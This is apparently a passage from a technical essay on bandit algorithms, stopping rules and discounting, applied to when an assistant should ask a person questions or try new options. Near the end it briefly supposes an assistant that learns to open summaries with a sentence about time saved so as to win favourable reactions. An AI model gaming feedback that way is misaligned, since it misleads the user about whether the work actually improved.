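The experimenters tested the mind-changing rule over 10,000 rounds at prices of 2 and 50 per observation, using arms that either succeed or fail. One competing method estimated the value of several observations at once. Another asked with probability 1/t in round t, and a third stopped asking once its bandit algorithm had settled on a single arm. Neither of the last two adjusts for the price, so they sometimes did badly. The mind-changing rule was never quite the best, but it performed more reliably than the others as the price changed.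 In a problem with six arms, where the best succeeded 70% of the time and the next best 50%, it did slightly better at a price of 2 than stopping at a preset time, and its results depended much less on how the experimenters tuned it. Committing to the second-best arm in that problem would lose an expected 2,000 in reward over the whole run, which equals the total price of 1,000 observations at 2 each or 40 at 50 each.

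The rule can still be far off. When her answers are right 65% of the time, the agent needs at least two answers to change its mind, and committing now loses 3 minutes per decision compared with knowing the truth. With m = 2 and α = 1, the rule has the agent ask whenever more than 8 decisions remain, although asking is worthwhile only when at least 33 remain. This happens because L is the value of perfect knowledge, and two unreliable answers are worth much less. Setting α to about a quarter would correct this case, but the right value depends on the problem.

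In later tests, the rule made agents ask too much in some tasks and stop too early in others. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, adapted the rule to tasks with several connected states and found that agents asked far too often unless the rule was tuned separately for each group of tasks. Tucker and colleagues tried it on two-armed bandits, where agents committed to an arm earlier than with the researchers' own methods and were much more likely to pick the wrong one. This did little harm when the arms were close in value or the horizon was short, but the losses became large as either the gap or the horizon grew.

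### Planners that undervalue their first question

Schulze and Evans attempted something closer to full planning. Their agent simulates many possible futures, including what it might observe and how its beliefs would change, and picks the course that does best on average. One test had two arms, with success rates of 0.2 and 0.8, and each observation reduced the agent's total reward by 0.5. With very few rounds, the best policy is to choose at random without ever asking. With 30 or 50 rounds, an ideal agent always asks in the first few. An existing planner almost never asked with 30 rounds and had only a low probability of asking with 50.

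The planner went wrong because in most of its simulated futures, the agent chose more or less at random after asking. A question is useful only if the agent uses the answer well, so asking looked like a waste. The planner then rarely asked, so it had no real observations from which to learn better. Schulze and Evans changed the simulations so that the simulated agent learned from the answers. With more than 15 rounds, their version came close to the best possible result. With 12 rounds, it often failed to ask, though an ideal agent still would. Even after 100,000 simulations of a 15-round problem, it wrongly rated not asking as the better first move. Any agent that judges a question by imagining its own future could make the same mistake if it imagines ignoring the answer.

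### Why asking comes first and then ends

In all of these bandits, the best policy asks for a while and then stops for good. An agent that doesn't ask learns nothing and has fewer rounds left, which is the reason Krueger and colleagues gave for not putting a question off. Tucker and colleagues add that the result holds for any algorithm whose choice to ask depends only on what it has observed. If it doesn't ask, its observations stay the same, so it makes the same choice in every later round.

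*The Price of Knowledge* (Schur, Lago and Fiez, 2026) gives a more general proof that a policy that asks first and then stops can match any other. The rounds of any policy, however irregularly it spreads its questions, can be reordered so that those with an observation come first. The agent still sees the same observations, because the rewards don't depend on the date and it learned nothing in the other rounds. In the remaining rounds, the agent repeats a single action, picked at random from those the original policy would have taken without observing. The expected total is the same as before.

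The proof assumes that all rounds count equally, that the rewards stay the same, and that the agent learns only by asking. If any of these assumptions fails, an agent that was right to stop asking may later be right to start again.

**New evidence.** Suppose answers are perfectly reliable, ten decisions remain and the agent is 90% sure that the person wants the action. It shouldn't ask, because at that confidence a question is worth asking only if at least 13 decisions remain. After the first decision, it sees her undo the action, and its confidence falls to 50%. A question is now worth asking with only three decisions left, and nine remain. An agent that has stopped asking should therefore keep watching for evidence it can get without asking. It may also do better to delay its first question. Krueger and colleagues note that an agent in an unfamiliar environment can sometimes learn where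 its actions lead without asking, and then ask only about the outcomes it can influence.

**Rising stakes.** A rise in stakes should restart the agent's questions only if the agent didn't expect it. Suppose that with three decisions left, a perfect answer is worth 9 minutes but takes 12 to get, so the agent acts. If it then learns that the last two decisions will have payoffs ten times larger, the answer is worth 60 minutes and it should ask. Had it known about the larger payoffs from the start, it would have counted them in its first calculation and asked immediately.

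An agent can be right to delay a question if it expects the question to take less of the person's time later. Suppose six decisions remain, and the answer is worth 3 minutes of her time for each decision made with it. She is in a meeting, so asking now would take 12 minutes, but she will be free after the next decision, and asking then would take 3. Asking now gains 6 × 3 − 12 = 6 minutes, while acting once and then asking gains 5 × 3 − 3 = 12.

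**Changing values.** Suppose she says "yes", but before each later decision there is a 5% chance that she forms her preference again, with the original 0.7 probability of wanting the action. The agent's estimate of the probability that she doesn't want the action starts at zero and rises to 12% after ten decisions and 24% after thirty. By then, asking the same question again would save an average of about 24 minutes over the next 25 decisions, twice the time that asking takes.

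### When the agent does not know how long it has

Tucker and colleagues' stopping rules use the horizon directly. The simplest fixes the number of observations in advance, in proportion to (n/c)^(2/3). A more flexible rule stops when the agent can tell with high confidence which arm is best, or when the largest gap it still considers plausible is too small to be worth measuring. A longer horizon makes smaller gaps worth measuring. Under a third rule, the agent multiplies the number of rounds left by how much one more observation would lower its upper limit on loss per round, and asks only if the result exceeds c. This rule also lets the agent start asking again when an unfamiliar situation comes up.

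They tested the third rule on records of which articles visitors to Yahoo's front page had clicked. It did as well as a regression model trained on all of the data with no penalty for using it. They also tested an agent that didn't know its horizon. It started with a guess and doubled the guess each time the work ran past it, keeping everything it had learned. This did no harm in their experiments. Each doubling makes information more valuable again, so such an agent asks questions in bursts.

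Merlis, Efroni and Mannor (2021), in *Query-Reward Tradeoffs in Multi-Armed Bandits*, counted questions separately from lost reward and asked how many an agent needs if it must do well on every problem, however long it runs. If a single arm is best, the agent needs only a number of observations proportional to the logarithm of the number of rounds. If two arms tie for best, it generally needs more, because it can't distinguish a tie from a very small difference. An agent that loses reward with each question and knows its horizon should instead ask less when arms tie, because it loses nothing by choosing either one. They also show that if an agent keeps asking needlessly, subtracting even a tiny fixed amount of reward per question makes its total loss grow in proportion to time.

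Some questions take more effort to answer than others, as when an agent asks someone to assess a forty-page contract rather than say whether she liked a short email. Schur and colleagues designed an algorithm that weighs the difficulty of each observation against what it reveals about similar options. In simulations where one option was much harder to observe than the rest, the algorithm's total loss hardly changed as they increased that difficulty, because it inferred the option's value from similar options that were easier to observe. Methods that ignored differences in difficulty lost more and more. The algorithm's advantage depends on similar options having similar value.

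### Stopping rules for learning preferences

Robotics researchers faced the same problem when they taught robots by asking people which of two movements they preferred. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) scored each question by its information gain, which is the number of bits by which the robot expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the person's reward function. As in Dong and colleagues' rule, the robot subtracts a penalty from each question's score and stops asking when no score is still above zero.

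This rule looks only one question ahead, but Bıyık and colleagues prove that it stops at the right time when questions are valued by the information they provide. Their proof relies on information having diminishing returns: a question gives the robot no more information after other answers than it would on its own. If the best next question isn't worth asking, no series of further questions is either. Answers don't always have diminishing returns when they are valued by how much they improve a decision. In the case where answers are right 65% of the time, the first answer provides about 0.056 bits and the second no more than that on average. But the first answer alone is worth nothing to the decision, while the two together are worth 0.41 minutes each time.

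However, the proof covers only lists of questions that the robot fixes in advance, and a robot can also choose its second question based on the first answer. If the first answer reveals which of many possible follow-ups is the informative one, the pair can be worth more than either question seemed to be alone. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that information gain lacks the stronger property that would rule this out.

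A more serious limitation is that bits measure neither stakes nor horizon. Unless the designer adjusts the cost by hand, a robot that will perform a task once would stop asking after the same answers as one that will perform it a thousand times. The researchers used 100 simulated people to set a constant in the cost, then tested the rule on 100 others. In all four environments, it stopped the questions close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest. These tests confirm that the rule optimises its own measure, but they don't show whether the robot's behaviour afterwards was worth the questions.

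Bıyık and colleagues also show that the robot should watch people demonstrate a task before it asks them questions. A demonstration is equally informative before or after the questions, but seeing one first helps the robot choose better questions. In one of their user studies, the robot needed about 45 seconds to generate each question, and several participants complained about the wait.

More recent rules often set a tolerance for error instead of a penalty for each question. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) describes a way to pick the best of several alternatives by asking someone to compare them in pairs. After n initial comparisons, the procedure continues until a bound based on a 5% tolerance for loss falls to 0.10, or until it has made another 2n comparisons. Compared with a rival method under the same stopping rule, it asked slightly more questions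 and had a somewhat higher estimated rate of finding the best alternative in all six test scenarios. Neither limit depends on how often the person will use the result, so someone choosing lunch would get the same number of questions as someone choosing a supplier for the next ten years.

The best number of questions also depends on whose welfare counts most. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) uses data on how 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi. A simulated assistant asks each person about some of the ten, starting with the most informative, and fills in the rest with the most likely answers. If success is measured by average welfare, minus 0.3 for each question, four questions are best. The best number rises to all ten as the measure gives more weight to the people the assistant serves worst. The assistant's guesses already suit people with common tastes, so most of the benefit of further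 questions goes to people with unusual ones.

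## Learning what people value by trying things

An agent can also learn what someone wants by acting and watching how she reacts. The running example has ruled this out so far, but suppose her reaction immediately and clearly shows whether she wanted the action. If the agent acts first, it gains an average of 4 minutes on the first decision and 7 on each later one, because it repeats the action only if she liked it. If it asks first, it gains an average of 7 minutes on every decision, but asking takes 12 minutes of her time. Asking therefore gains only 3 minutes more than acting first, which is less than the 12 minutes it takes, however many decisions remain. A long horizon favors asking only when the agent can't learn the same thing by acting.

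Trying an action also loses time on average when the agent expects it to go badly. If the agent is only 30% sure that she wants the action, trying it once loses an average of 4 minutes, then gains an average of 3 on each later decision. The trial is worthwhile if three or more decisions are left, while a 12-minute question is worthwhile only if there are at least five. But the trial has a 70% chance of wasting 10 minutes of her time.

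Reactions are rarely this clear. Someone may ignore a good summary because she is busy, or praise a poor one because she is in a good mood. The agent then needs several trials to learn what it could have learned from one honest answer, and it has to decide when to give up on an option that keeps getting poor reactions.

### One uncertain option against a known one

Suppose an assistant prepares a daily summary of someone's email. She finds the usual format useful on a known share of days, and the assistant is considering a new format she has never seen. Statisticians call this a one-armed bandit, because only one of the two options has an unknown success rate. *The Application of Two-Armed Bandit Strategies to Clinical Trials* (Berry, 1976) gives the medical version, in which doctors compare an experimental treatment with a standard one they have used many times.

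Bradt, Johnson and Karlin solved the problem in 1956, as Lattimore (2015) describes in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*. The agent calculates an index for the uncertain option using only its current belief about that option and the number of decisions left. It tries the uncertain option while the index is higher than the known option's value, then switches to the known option. It never has a reason to switch back, because the known option teaches it nothing about the uncertain one and the index falls as the decisions run out.

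The index is the success rate λ at which a known option would be exactly as good as starting with the uncertain one. It is easy to calculate for short horizons. Suppose the agent starts out treating every success rate for the new format as equally likely. After s successes and f failures, it estimates that rate as (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), which is 1/2 before any trial, 2/3 after one success and 1/3 after one failure.

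With one decision left, the new format succeeds with probability 1/2, so the index is 0.500.

With two decisions left, the agent tries the new format once, repeats it after a success and returns to the usual one after a failure. The expected number of successes is

1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × λ = 5/6 + λ/2.

Using the known format twice gives 2λ. The two are equal when λ = 5/9, so the index is 0.556.

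With three decisions left, the agent uses the known format twice after an initial failure. After an initial success, it tries the new format again and keeps it for the last decision only if that trial succeeds too. The expected number of successes is

1/2 + 1/2 × (2/3 + 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × λ) + 1/2 × 2λ = 13/12 + 7λ/6.

This equals 3λ when λ = 13/22, so the index is 0.591. If she finds the usual format useful on 58% of days, the assistant should try the new format when three decisions are left, but not when two are left.

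Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, calculated the index for longer horizons, starting from the same belief:

| Record of the new option | Index with 1 decision left | With 40 left | With 80 left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One success | 0.667 | 0.870 | 0.900 |
| Never tried | 0.500 | 0.811 | 0.856 |
| One failure | 0.333 | 0.620 | 0.680 |
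| Two failures | 0.250 | 0.488 | 0.546 |
| Three failures | 0.200 | 0.396 | 0.450 |

Suppose the usual option succeeds 60% of the time. An agent with one decision left shouldn't try an untested alternative. With 40 or 80 decisions left, it should try the alternative, try it again if it fails once, and return to the usual option if it fails twice.

### Why the bonus for uncertainty vanishes

The difference between an option's index and its expected value is a bonus for uncertainty. It measures how much the agent can gain in later decisions from what it learns by trying the option. In the table, an untested option has a bonus of 0.356 with 80 decisions left and none with one left. The agent can't use anything it learns from its last decision, so it should choose the option with the highest expected value.

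Lattimore worked out how the bonus depends on the horizon when rewards follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the agent's belief about an option's average reward is also normal, with mean ν and standard deviation σ, and m decisions remain. The index is then

ν + σ × √(2 log β),

where β is at most m/(log m)^(3/2). It is at least a constant times the smaller of that figure and mσ²/√log(mσ²). (Lattimore replaces any logarithm below 1 with 1.) With one decision left, β is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the bonus disappears. The upper bound limits the bonus to about 1.5σ with 10 decisions left, 2.2σ with 100, 2.8σ with 1,000 and 3.4σ with 10,000. Multiplying the horizon by a thousand therefore little more than doubles this limit. Very close to the end, the true bonus is much smaller than the limit. With two decisions left and σ = 1, it is only 0.195.

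The lower bound also depends on how much the agent already knows. If it starts with no information and tries an option k times, σ² is 1/k, so mσ² is the number of decisions left divided by the number of trials so far. This suggests that a few trials remove most of the bonus when the horizon is short. Kaufmann (2016), in *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation*, proved that simpler rules with this kind of bonus, which shrinks as an option is tried more, are as good as any rule can be over very long horizons.

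Some popular algorithms ignore the horizon. The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, gives each option a bonus that grows with the logarithm of the time elapsed and shrinks as the agent tries that option. The bonus of a neglected option therefore keeps rising until the end. An assistant that used UCB might try a format its user dislikes on its last day, when nobody could benefit from the result. Lattimore notes that algorithms whose bonus fades towards the end perform better in practice.

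### When both options are uncertain

If the agent is unsure about both options, it can calculate an index for each and choose the option with the higher index. Villar and colleagues' figures show how the horizon can change the choice. Suppose one format has succeeded once in three trials and another five times in ten. Starting from the same belief as before, the agent expects success rates of 40% and 50%. With 80 decisions left, the less tested format has the higher index (0.655 to 0.638). With 40 left, the more tested format's index is higher by less than 0.001, and with one left it is higher by 0.1.

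This method is no longer exactly optimal. Lattimore gives an example with two decisions left and two options with normally distributed rewards. The agent expects an average of 0 from the first, with a variance of 1, and a slightly higher average from the second, with a variance of 1/2. If that higher average is 0.1, the second option has the higher index, but the agent would do better to start with the first. An index compares an option with a fixed alternative, but here the alternative might also turn out better or worse than expected. The loss in this example is only about 0.02, and in Lattimore's experiments with two options, the index rule and the optimal plan behaved almost identically.

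An agent can also calculate the optimal plan by backward induction. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) shows that this is more practical than researchers had assumed. A computer with 32 gigabytes of memory could produce a complete plan for 1,440 decisions, or just the best first move for 4,440. If every success rate is equally likely at the start, the optimal plan for 3,000 decisions yields only about five fewer successes than knowing the better option from the beginning.

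When both options are uncertain, the best plan may switch between them any number of times. An agent that has settled on one option keeps learning about it, and a run of bad results can make the other look better again.

### Testing first and then committing

Companies often use a simpler method to choose between two versions of a website. They show each version to the same number of visitors, then keep the one that did better. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, studied how long such a test should last and how much it loses compared with a method that never commits.

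Suppose the agent will make T decisions, and the two options differ in average reward by Δ. The agent knows the size of this gap but not which option is better. Individual rewards again have a standard deviation of 1. If the agent tries each option n times and then commits, its expected regret is

Δ × [n + (T − 2n) × P(wrong)],

where P(wrong) is the probability that the worse option wins the test. A longer test means more uses of the worse option but less risk of committing to it. The best balance is close to

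n = (2/Δ²) × W(T²Δ⁴/32π), rounded up,

where W(y) is the Lambert function, the number w for which w × eʷ = y. With a gap of 0.5, this gives:

| Decisions (T) | Trials per option (n) | Share of decisions spent testing | Chance of committing to the worse option | Expected regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 12 | 24% | 11% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 39 | 7.8% | 1.4% | 26 |
| 10,000 | 71 | 1.4% | 0.14% | 43 |

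When T = 100, for example, T²Δ⁴/32π is 6.2, W of that is about 1.45, and 8 × 1.45 rounds up to 12. With a hundred times as many decisions, the agent should run only about six times as many trials, because each extra trial cuts the risk of a wrong choice by a similar proportion. The gap matters more than the number of decisions. With 1,000 decisions, the agent should try each option 15 times if the gap is 1, and 86 times if it is 0.25.

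The agent can save trials by checking the results as they come in. Abraham Wald showed in the 1940s that a sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, needs far fewer observations on average than a test of fixed length. In Garivier and colleagues' version, the agent alternates between the options and stops when one leads in total reward by log(TΔ²)/Δ. With a gap Δ of 0.5 and T = 1,000 decisions, the required lead is 11. The better option gains about 0.5 on the other with each pair of trials, so the test takes roughly 22 trials per option, compared with 39 for the fixed-length test. For 10,000 decisions, it takes roughly 31 instead of 71.

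If the agent doesn't know the gap, no fixed length works well for every case, because a test long enough for a small gap wastes trials on a large one. A sequential test still works, though the agent needs stronger evidence before stopping. An agent with a prior belief about the options can choose a fixed length that is best on average. Jacko reports that if all success rates are equally likely at the start, the best total number of trials approaches √(2T), which is about 45 for 1,000 decisions and 141 for 10,000.

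### Why committing once doubles the loss

For very long horizons, regret grows like C × log(T)/Δ. Garivier and colleagues found the smallest possible constant C for each kind of strategy:

| What the agent knows | Test of fixed length, then commit | Sequential test, then commit | Never commit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size of the gap | 4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Nothing about the gap | No test achieves this | 4 | 2 |

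These constants describe how fast regret grows, and actual regret can be well below C × log(T)/Δ. With C = 4, a gap of 0.5 and 10,000 decisions, this formula gives 74, compared with 43 in the earlier table.

Having to commit doubles the constant, whether or not the agent knows the gap. During a test, the agent divides its trials equally, so its estimates of both options are uncertain. If each estimate rests on n trials, their difference has a variance of 2/n. An agent that never commits uses the option that looks better most of the time, and loses nothing by this if that option is better. It soon knows that option's average almost exactly, so the variance of the difference falls to about 1/n, where n is now the number of trials of the other option. It therefore needs only half as many trials of the worse option to be equally sure.

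In *Double Explore-then-Commit*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2020) turned this explanation into an algorithm. The agent runs a short test, uses the winner for a long time, and then returns to the rejected option to compare it with the winner's well-established average. It commits for good only after this second test. This lowers the constant to 1/2 with a known gap and 2 with an unknown one, the same as for strategies that never commit. A version for two options also needs to review its results only a small, fixed number of times, however long the horizon. That would suit an assistant whose user gives feedback in occasional batches.

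Berry gives an example with a short horizon. One treatment cures 75% of patients and the other 25%, but the doctors don't know which is which. The statistician Marvin Zelen proposed switching treatments after each failure during an initial period, then committing to the apparent winner. With 100 patients and an initial period of 14, this cures an average of 72.6. A greedy rule, which always uses the treatment with the larger surplus of successes over failures, cures an average of 74.0. Doctors who knew the better treatment from the start would cure an average of 75, so committing raises the expected loss from 1.0 to 2.4 cures. The greedy rule works so well here because, as explained earlier, the two cure rates add up to a known number.

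Committing isn't always this harmful. In Garivier and colleagues' simulations with an unknown gap, a sequential test followed by commitment did very well on short horizons. The other strategies overtook it only when TΔ² was much larger than 10, which for a gap of 0.5 means many more than 40 decisions. An assistant with a few dozen decisions left could therefore run a simple test and commit without losing much.

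In an ordinary bandit problem, the agent sees the reaction to everything it does without any added penalty, so it has no reason to ignore a result that contradicts its earlier choice. It therefore doesn't need a definite point at which to stop checking results, which suits the setting of Krueger and colleagues, where each question carries a penalty.

### Where the bandit model fits people badly

Trials can hurt people. In a bandit problem, a failed trial is just a low reward that later successes can make up for. Berry points out that the optimal plan may be to keep using a new treatment through an arbitrarily long run of failures if enough patients are still to come. In Villar and colleagues' figures, an agent with 80 decisions left should still prefer a new option that has failed five times in a row if the usual one succeeds only 30% of the time. Persisting like this may be reasonable for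 email summaries, but it is much harder to defend if each failure hurts a different person or if the harm can't be undone.

An agent that minimises this harm collects poor evidence. Villar and colleagues simulated trials with 148 patients, in which the standard treatment worked 30% of the time and a new one 50%. An equal split produced 59 successes on average, and the data showed that the new treatment was better in 81% of trials. The index rule for finite horizons produced 71 successes on average, but the data showed the difference in only 28% of trials. The rule gave the standard treatment to an average of about 16 patients, which was too few for a reliable comparison.

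The index rule's data also underestimated the standard treatment's success rate, which averaged 20% instead of 30%. When an option happens to give poor results early on, the agent stops using it and so never corrects the estimate. Notes from such an assistant would tend to exaggerate how much its user disliked the options it had dropped, and a successor might rely on those notes. For trials with several new treatments, Villar and colleagues suggest giving a fixed share of patients the standard treatment and using a bandit rule for the rest. An assistant could likewise keep using the familiar option some of the time, although its user would lose a little each time the new option was better.

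Reactions can also arrive too late. With 200 patients in Berry's example of the 75% and 25% treatments, the best possible success rate falls from 74.5% to 62% if each result arrives only after 100 more people have been treated. Similarly, someone may need months to discover that she can't find anything in a new filing system. By then, an assistant that counted her initial silence as approval will have filed thousands more documents.

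Some reactions are misleading. Jacko explains that clinical trials often hide from patients and staff who is getting which treatment, because knowing it can bias how people behave, how staff judge the results and who drops out. An assistant usually can't hide its actions from the person it is helping. Suppose a user finds the assistant's usual format useful 60% of the time and says so honestly. A new format is useful only 50% of the time, but she politely praises a third of its failures, so it appears to succeed 67% of the time. More trials only make the assistant more certain of the wrong figure, and the loss grows with every decision that follows.

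Most index rules, as Kaufmann describes them, also calculate each option's index from that option's results alone. If a user complained about a 6 a.m. flight, an assistant that used such a rule to book flights would learn nothing about other early departures. When results for one option carry information about another, the best plan can be counterintuitive. Berry mentions an example by Bradt, Johnson and Karlin in which the agent should switch options after a success and stay after a failure.

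Finally, the standard model gives each option a fixed success rate that the agent can measure but not change, whereas an agent can change people's preferences by trying things. After two months of a new format, she may find the old one awkward only because she is no longer used to it, and the assistant will record a preference that its own trials created. The assistant might also get better reactions by starting each summary with a sentence about how much time it will save her. If it counts favourable reactions as successes, it will learn to keep that sentence whether or not the summaries improve.

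## How discounting changes the answer

Most of the calculations so far give the agent a fixed number of decisions and count them all equally. Designers often set up learning agents differently, with no end date and a discount factor γ that shrinks each later reward. In the running example, a perfect answer takes 12 minutes of the human's time and improves each decision by 3 minutes on average. Over an endless series of decisions, the agent values the answer at

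3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3/(1 − γ).

The agent should ask only if it values the whole series at more than 12 minutes, which requires γ to be above 0.75. An agent with γ = 0.7 values the series at 10 minutes, so it doesn't ask, however many decisions remain.

| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon | Value of the answer over an endless future | Fewest decisions for which asking pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
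| 0.7 | 3.3 | 10 | Never pays |
| 0.75 | 4 | 12 | Never pays |
| 0.76 | 4.2 | 12.5 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 15 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 300 | 5 |

An agent with γ = 0.9 needs five remaining decisions to justify asking, the same number as an agent that doesn't discount. Just above γ = 0.75, a small change in γ greatly changes the number needed. In general, if an answer adds v to the value of each decision and asking subtracts c, no horizon is long enough to justify asking unless γ is greater than 1 − v/c. An agent that is already 90% sure what the person wants needs γ above 0.917, and one that is 99% sure needs γ above 0.992.

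If the agent with γ = 0.7 went on to make 1,000 decisions, not asking would waste an average of 2,988 minutes of her time. Whether it should have asked depends on why it discounts the future.

### A random end date works like a discount factor

One good reason to discount is that the work may end. If the agent continues after each decision with probability γ, it reaches the decision t steps ahead with probability γᵗ, the same weight that discounting would give that decision. Katehakis and Derman (1985), in *Computing Optimal Sequential Allocation Rules In Clinical Trials*, interpret the discount factor this way, with 1 − γ as the chance that the whole experiment ends at any given step. An agent whose owner has a 30% chance of switching it off after each decision is therefore right to use γ = 0.7 and not ask, but an agent that uses the same γ with no risk of being switched off gives too little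 weight to its owner's future time.

An agent may face a random end and also care less about later rewards. Fudenberg and He (2026) multiply the chance of continuing by the discount factor in *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments*. If the agent has an 80% chance of continuing and a discount factor of 0.9 per decision, its overall factor is 0.72 and it shouldn't ask, although either factor alone would have justified asking.

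A constant chance of ending also means the agent's expected horizon never gets shorter. With γ = 0.8, the agent expects to make five decisions at the start, and it still expects to make five more if it is working after a hundred. Putting a question off by t decisions multiplies the net gain from asking it by γᵗ. Delay therefore shrinks a positive gain and can't make a negative one positive, so the agent should ask immediately or never, provided it learns nothing in the meantime.

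This changes if the agent doesn't know how likely the work is to end. Suppose the agent has a 90% chance of being on a short job, which has a 50% chance of ending after each decision, and a 10% chance of being on a long job, which has a 5% chance of ending after each decision. Short jobs last two decisions on average and long ones twenty, so the agent expects 3.8 decisions and shouldn't ask. If the work continues after the first decision, the chance that the job is long rises to 17%. The agent now expects 5.1 more decisions and should ask.

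### Discounting by the decision or by the day

The same γ can lead to different choices depending on whether it applies to each decision or to each day. If γ is 0.7 per day, an assistant that makes one decision a day never asks, but one that makes ten a day discounts by the tenth root of 0.7, about 0.965, from one decision to the next. Its effective horizon is then about 28.5 decisions, which makes the answer worth 86 minutes.

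If the designer sets γ = 0.7 per decision instead, neither assistant asks. The faster one looks only about a third of a day ahead, and an agent that made a decision every second would look about three seconds ahead. A discount factor that seemed reasonable for a slow agent can therefore make a fast one short-sighted.

Making decisions faster helps justify asking a question only if the agent gets more done. If the ten daily decisions are one day's work cut into pieces, the answer improves each by only 0.3 minutes. With γ = 0.7 per day, the total discounted benefit is 8.6 minutes, slightly less than the slow assistant's 10, because the benefits arrive through the day instead of all at its start.

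The designer should discount by time or by decision, depending on what could end the work. The user becomes more likely to change jobs or buy a newer model as time passes, and more likely to lose patience after a bad result as the agent makes more decisions. If only the risks that grow with time apply, a fast agent can expect to make many decisions before the work ends. But if each decision also has a 2% chance of ending the work, the agent will make at most 50 on average, however fast it is.

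### The Gittins index

Calculating an index for each uncertain option and picking the highest is exactly optimal when the agent has an endless future and a constant γ, but can fall slightly short of the best plan when a fixed number of decisions remain. John Gittins and D. M. Jones published the optimality result in 1974, after decades in which many researchers thought the problem hopeless.

The Gittins index of an option is the best average reward the agent can get from it if it may stop at any time. Let rₜ be the reward from try number t, counting from zero, and let τ be the number of tries before the agent stops, which can depend on the results so far. The index is the maximum, over all stopping rules, of

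E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(τ−1) r_(τ−1)] / E[1 + γ + … + γ^(τ−1)],

where E means the expected value. The top line is the expected discounted reward and the bottom line is the expected discounted number of tries.

In *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, Edwards (2019) finds the index the same way as the finite-horizon index, as the known reward exactly as good as starting with the uncertain option. Lattimore describes it as the price per round that a rational player would pay to use the option, with the freedom to stop.

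The assistant from the last section can send its user a new format of email summary, whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.5, the assistant's average reward is 0.5 if it tries the format once and stops. If it continues until the first failure, it expects 0.773 discounted successes from 1.386 discounted tries, an average of 0.557. The best plan also continues after a failure that follows two or more successes, which raises the average to 0.559.

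The following indices start from the same belief. Those for γ = 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 come from Katehakis and Derman, rescaled to rewards per step, and those for γ = 0.99 come from Villar and colleagues. With γ = 0, the index is the expected success rate.

| Record of the new format | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.75 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One success | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
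| Never tried | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| One failure | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Two failures | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.57 |

If the usual format succeeds 60% of the time, an assistant with a discount factor of γ = 0.5 never tries the new one. With γ = 0.75 or 0.9, it tries the new format but drops it if the first attempt fails. With γ = 0.99, it drops the new format only after two failures in a row.

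An untried format has a Gittins index of 0.87 at γ = 0.99, close to the finite-horizon index of 0.856 for an agent with 80 decisions left. But unlike the finite-horizon index, the Gittins index changes only when the agent tries the option. An assistant with a constant γ is therefore as willing to try an untried option after five years as on its first day.

Russo (2019), in *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices*, found a simple approximation to the index for very patient agents when rewards follow a normal distribution. As γ approaches 1, the index approaches the γ-quantile of the agent's belief about the option's average reward, which is the value that the average falls below with probability γ. This quantile is 2.33 standard deviations above the expected value at γ = 0.99 and 3.09 at γ = 0.999, so a tenfold longer effective horizon raises the bonus for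 uncertainty by only about a third.

The index also greatly reduces computation. Ten options with 100 possible records each have 10²⁰ combinations of records, but the agent can calculate each option's index separately. Edwards's program calculated 5,151 indices in just over four minutes on one computer. Villar and colleagues add that introducing new options partway through doesn't affect the indices of the others.

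### Why the index needs a constant discount factor

Suppose the agent plans one run of tries with option A and another with an unrelated option B. Let R be a run's expected discounted reward, measured from its own start, and W its expected discounted number of tries. If A goes first, the delay multiplies the value of B's run by 1 − (1 − γ)W_A on average. The two orders are therefore worth

A first: R_A + [1 − (1 − γ)W_A] × R_B

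B first: R_B + [1 − (1 − γ)W_B] × R_A.

Subtracting the second from the first shows that A should go first exactly when R_A/W_A is greater than R_B/W_B. The index maximises this ratio, so the agent can rank options by their indices without considering how the options combine.

The argument works because a delay shrinks every part of B's run in the same proportion. With a fixed last decision, a delay can cut off the end of B's run, so B's value depends on how long the agent spends on A. Under other patterns of discounting, a delay changes how much the early and late parts of the run count relative to each other. Lattimore cites a 1985 book by Donald Berry and Bert Fristedt for the result that geometric discounting (a constant γ) is the only kind under which the index rule is always optimal.

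The theorem also requires that options not change while the agent isn't using them (Chakravorty and Mahajan, 2014, *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation*). An assistant can't rely on the theorem if its user's taste for one format changes while it is sending her another.

The problem is simpler when only one option is uncertain. With a fixed horizon, an agent that switches to the known option should never switch back. Berry and Fristedt (1979), in *Bernoulli One-Armed Bandits*, showed that this rule also holds for a constant γ and many other discount patterns. The rule can fail if the stakes fall and then rise. If the second of three decisions doesn't matter and the third matters a lot, the agent may do best to use the known option first, test the uncertain one on the second decision and apply what it learns to the third.

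### Stopping while wrong

An agent that discounts can permanently stop learning while it is still wrong. In the running example, the agent with γ = 0.7 never asks, so if it learns nothing by acting, there is a 30% chance that it wastes her time at every decision forever.

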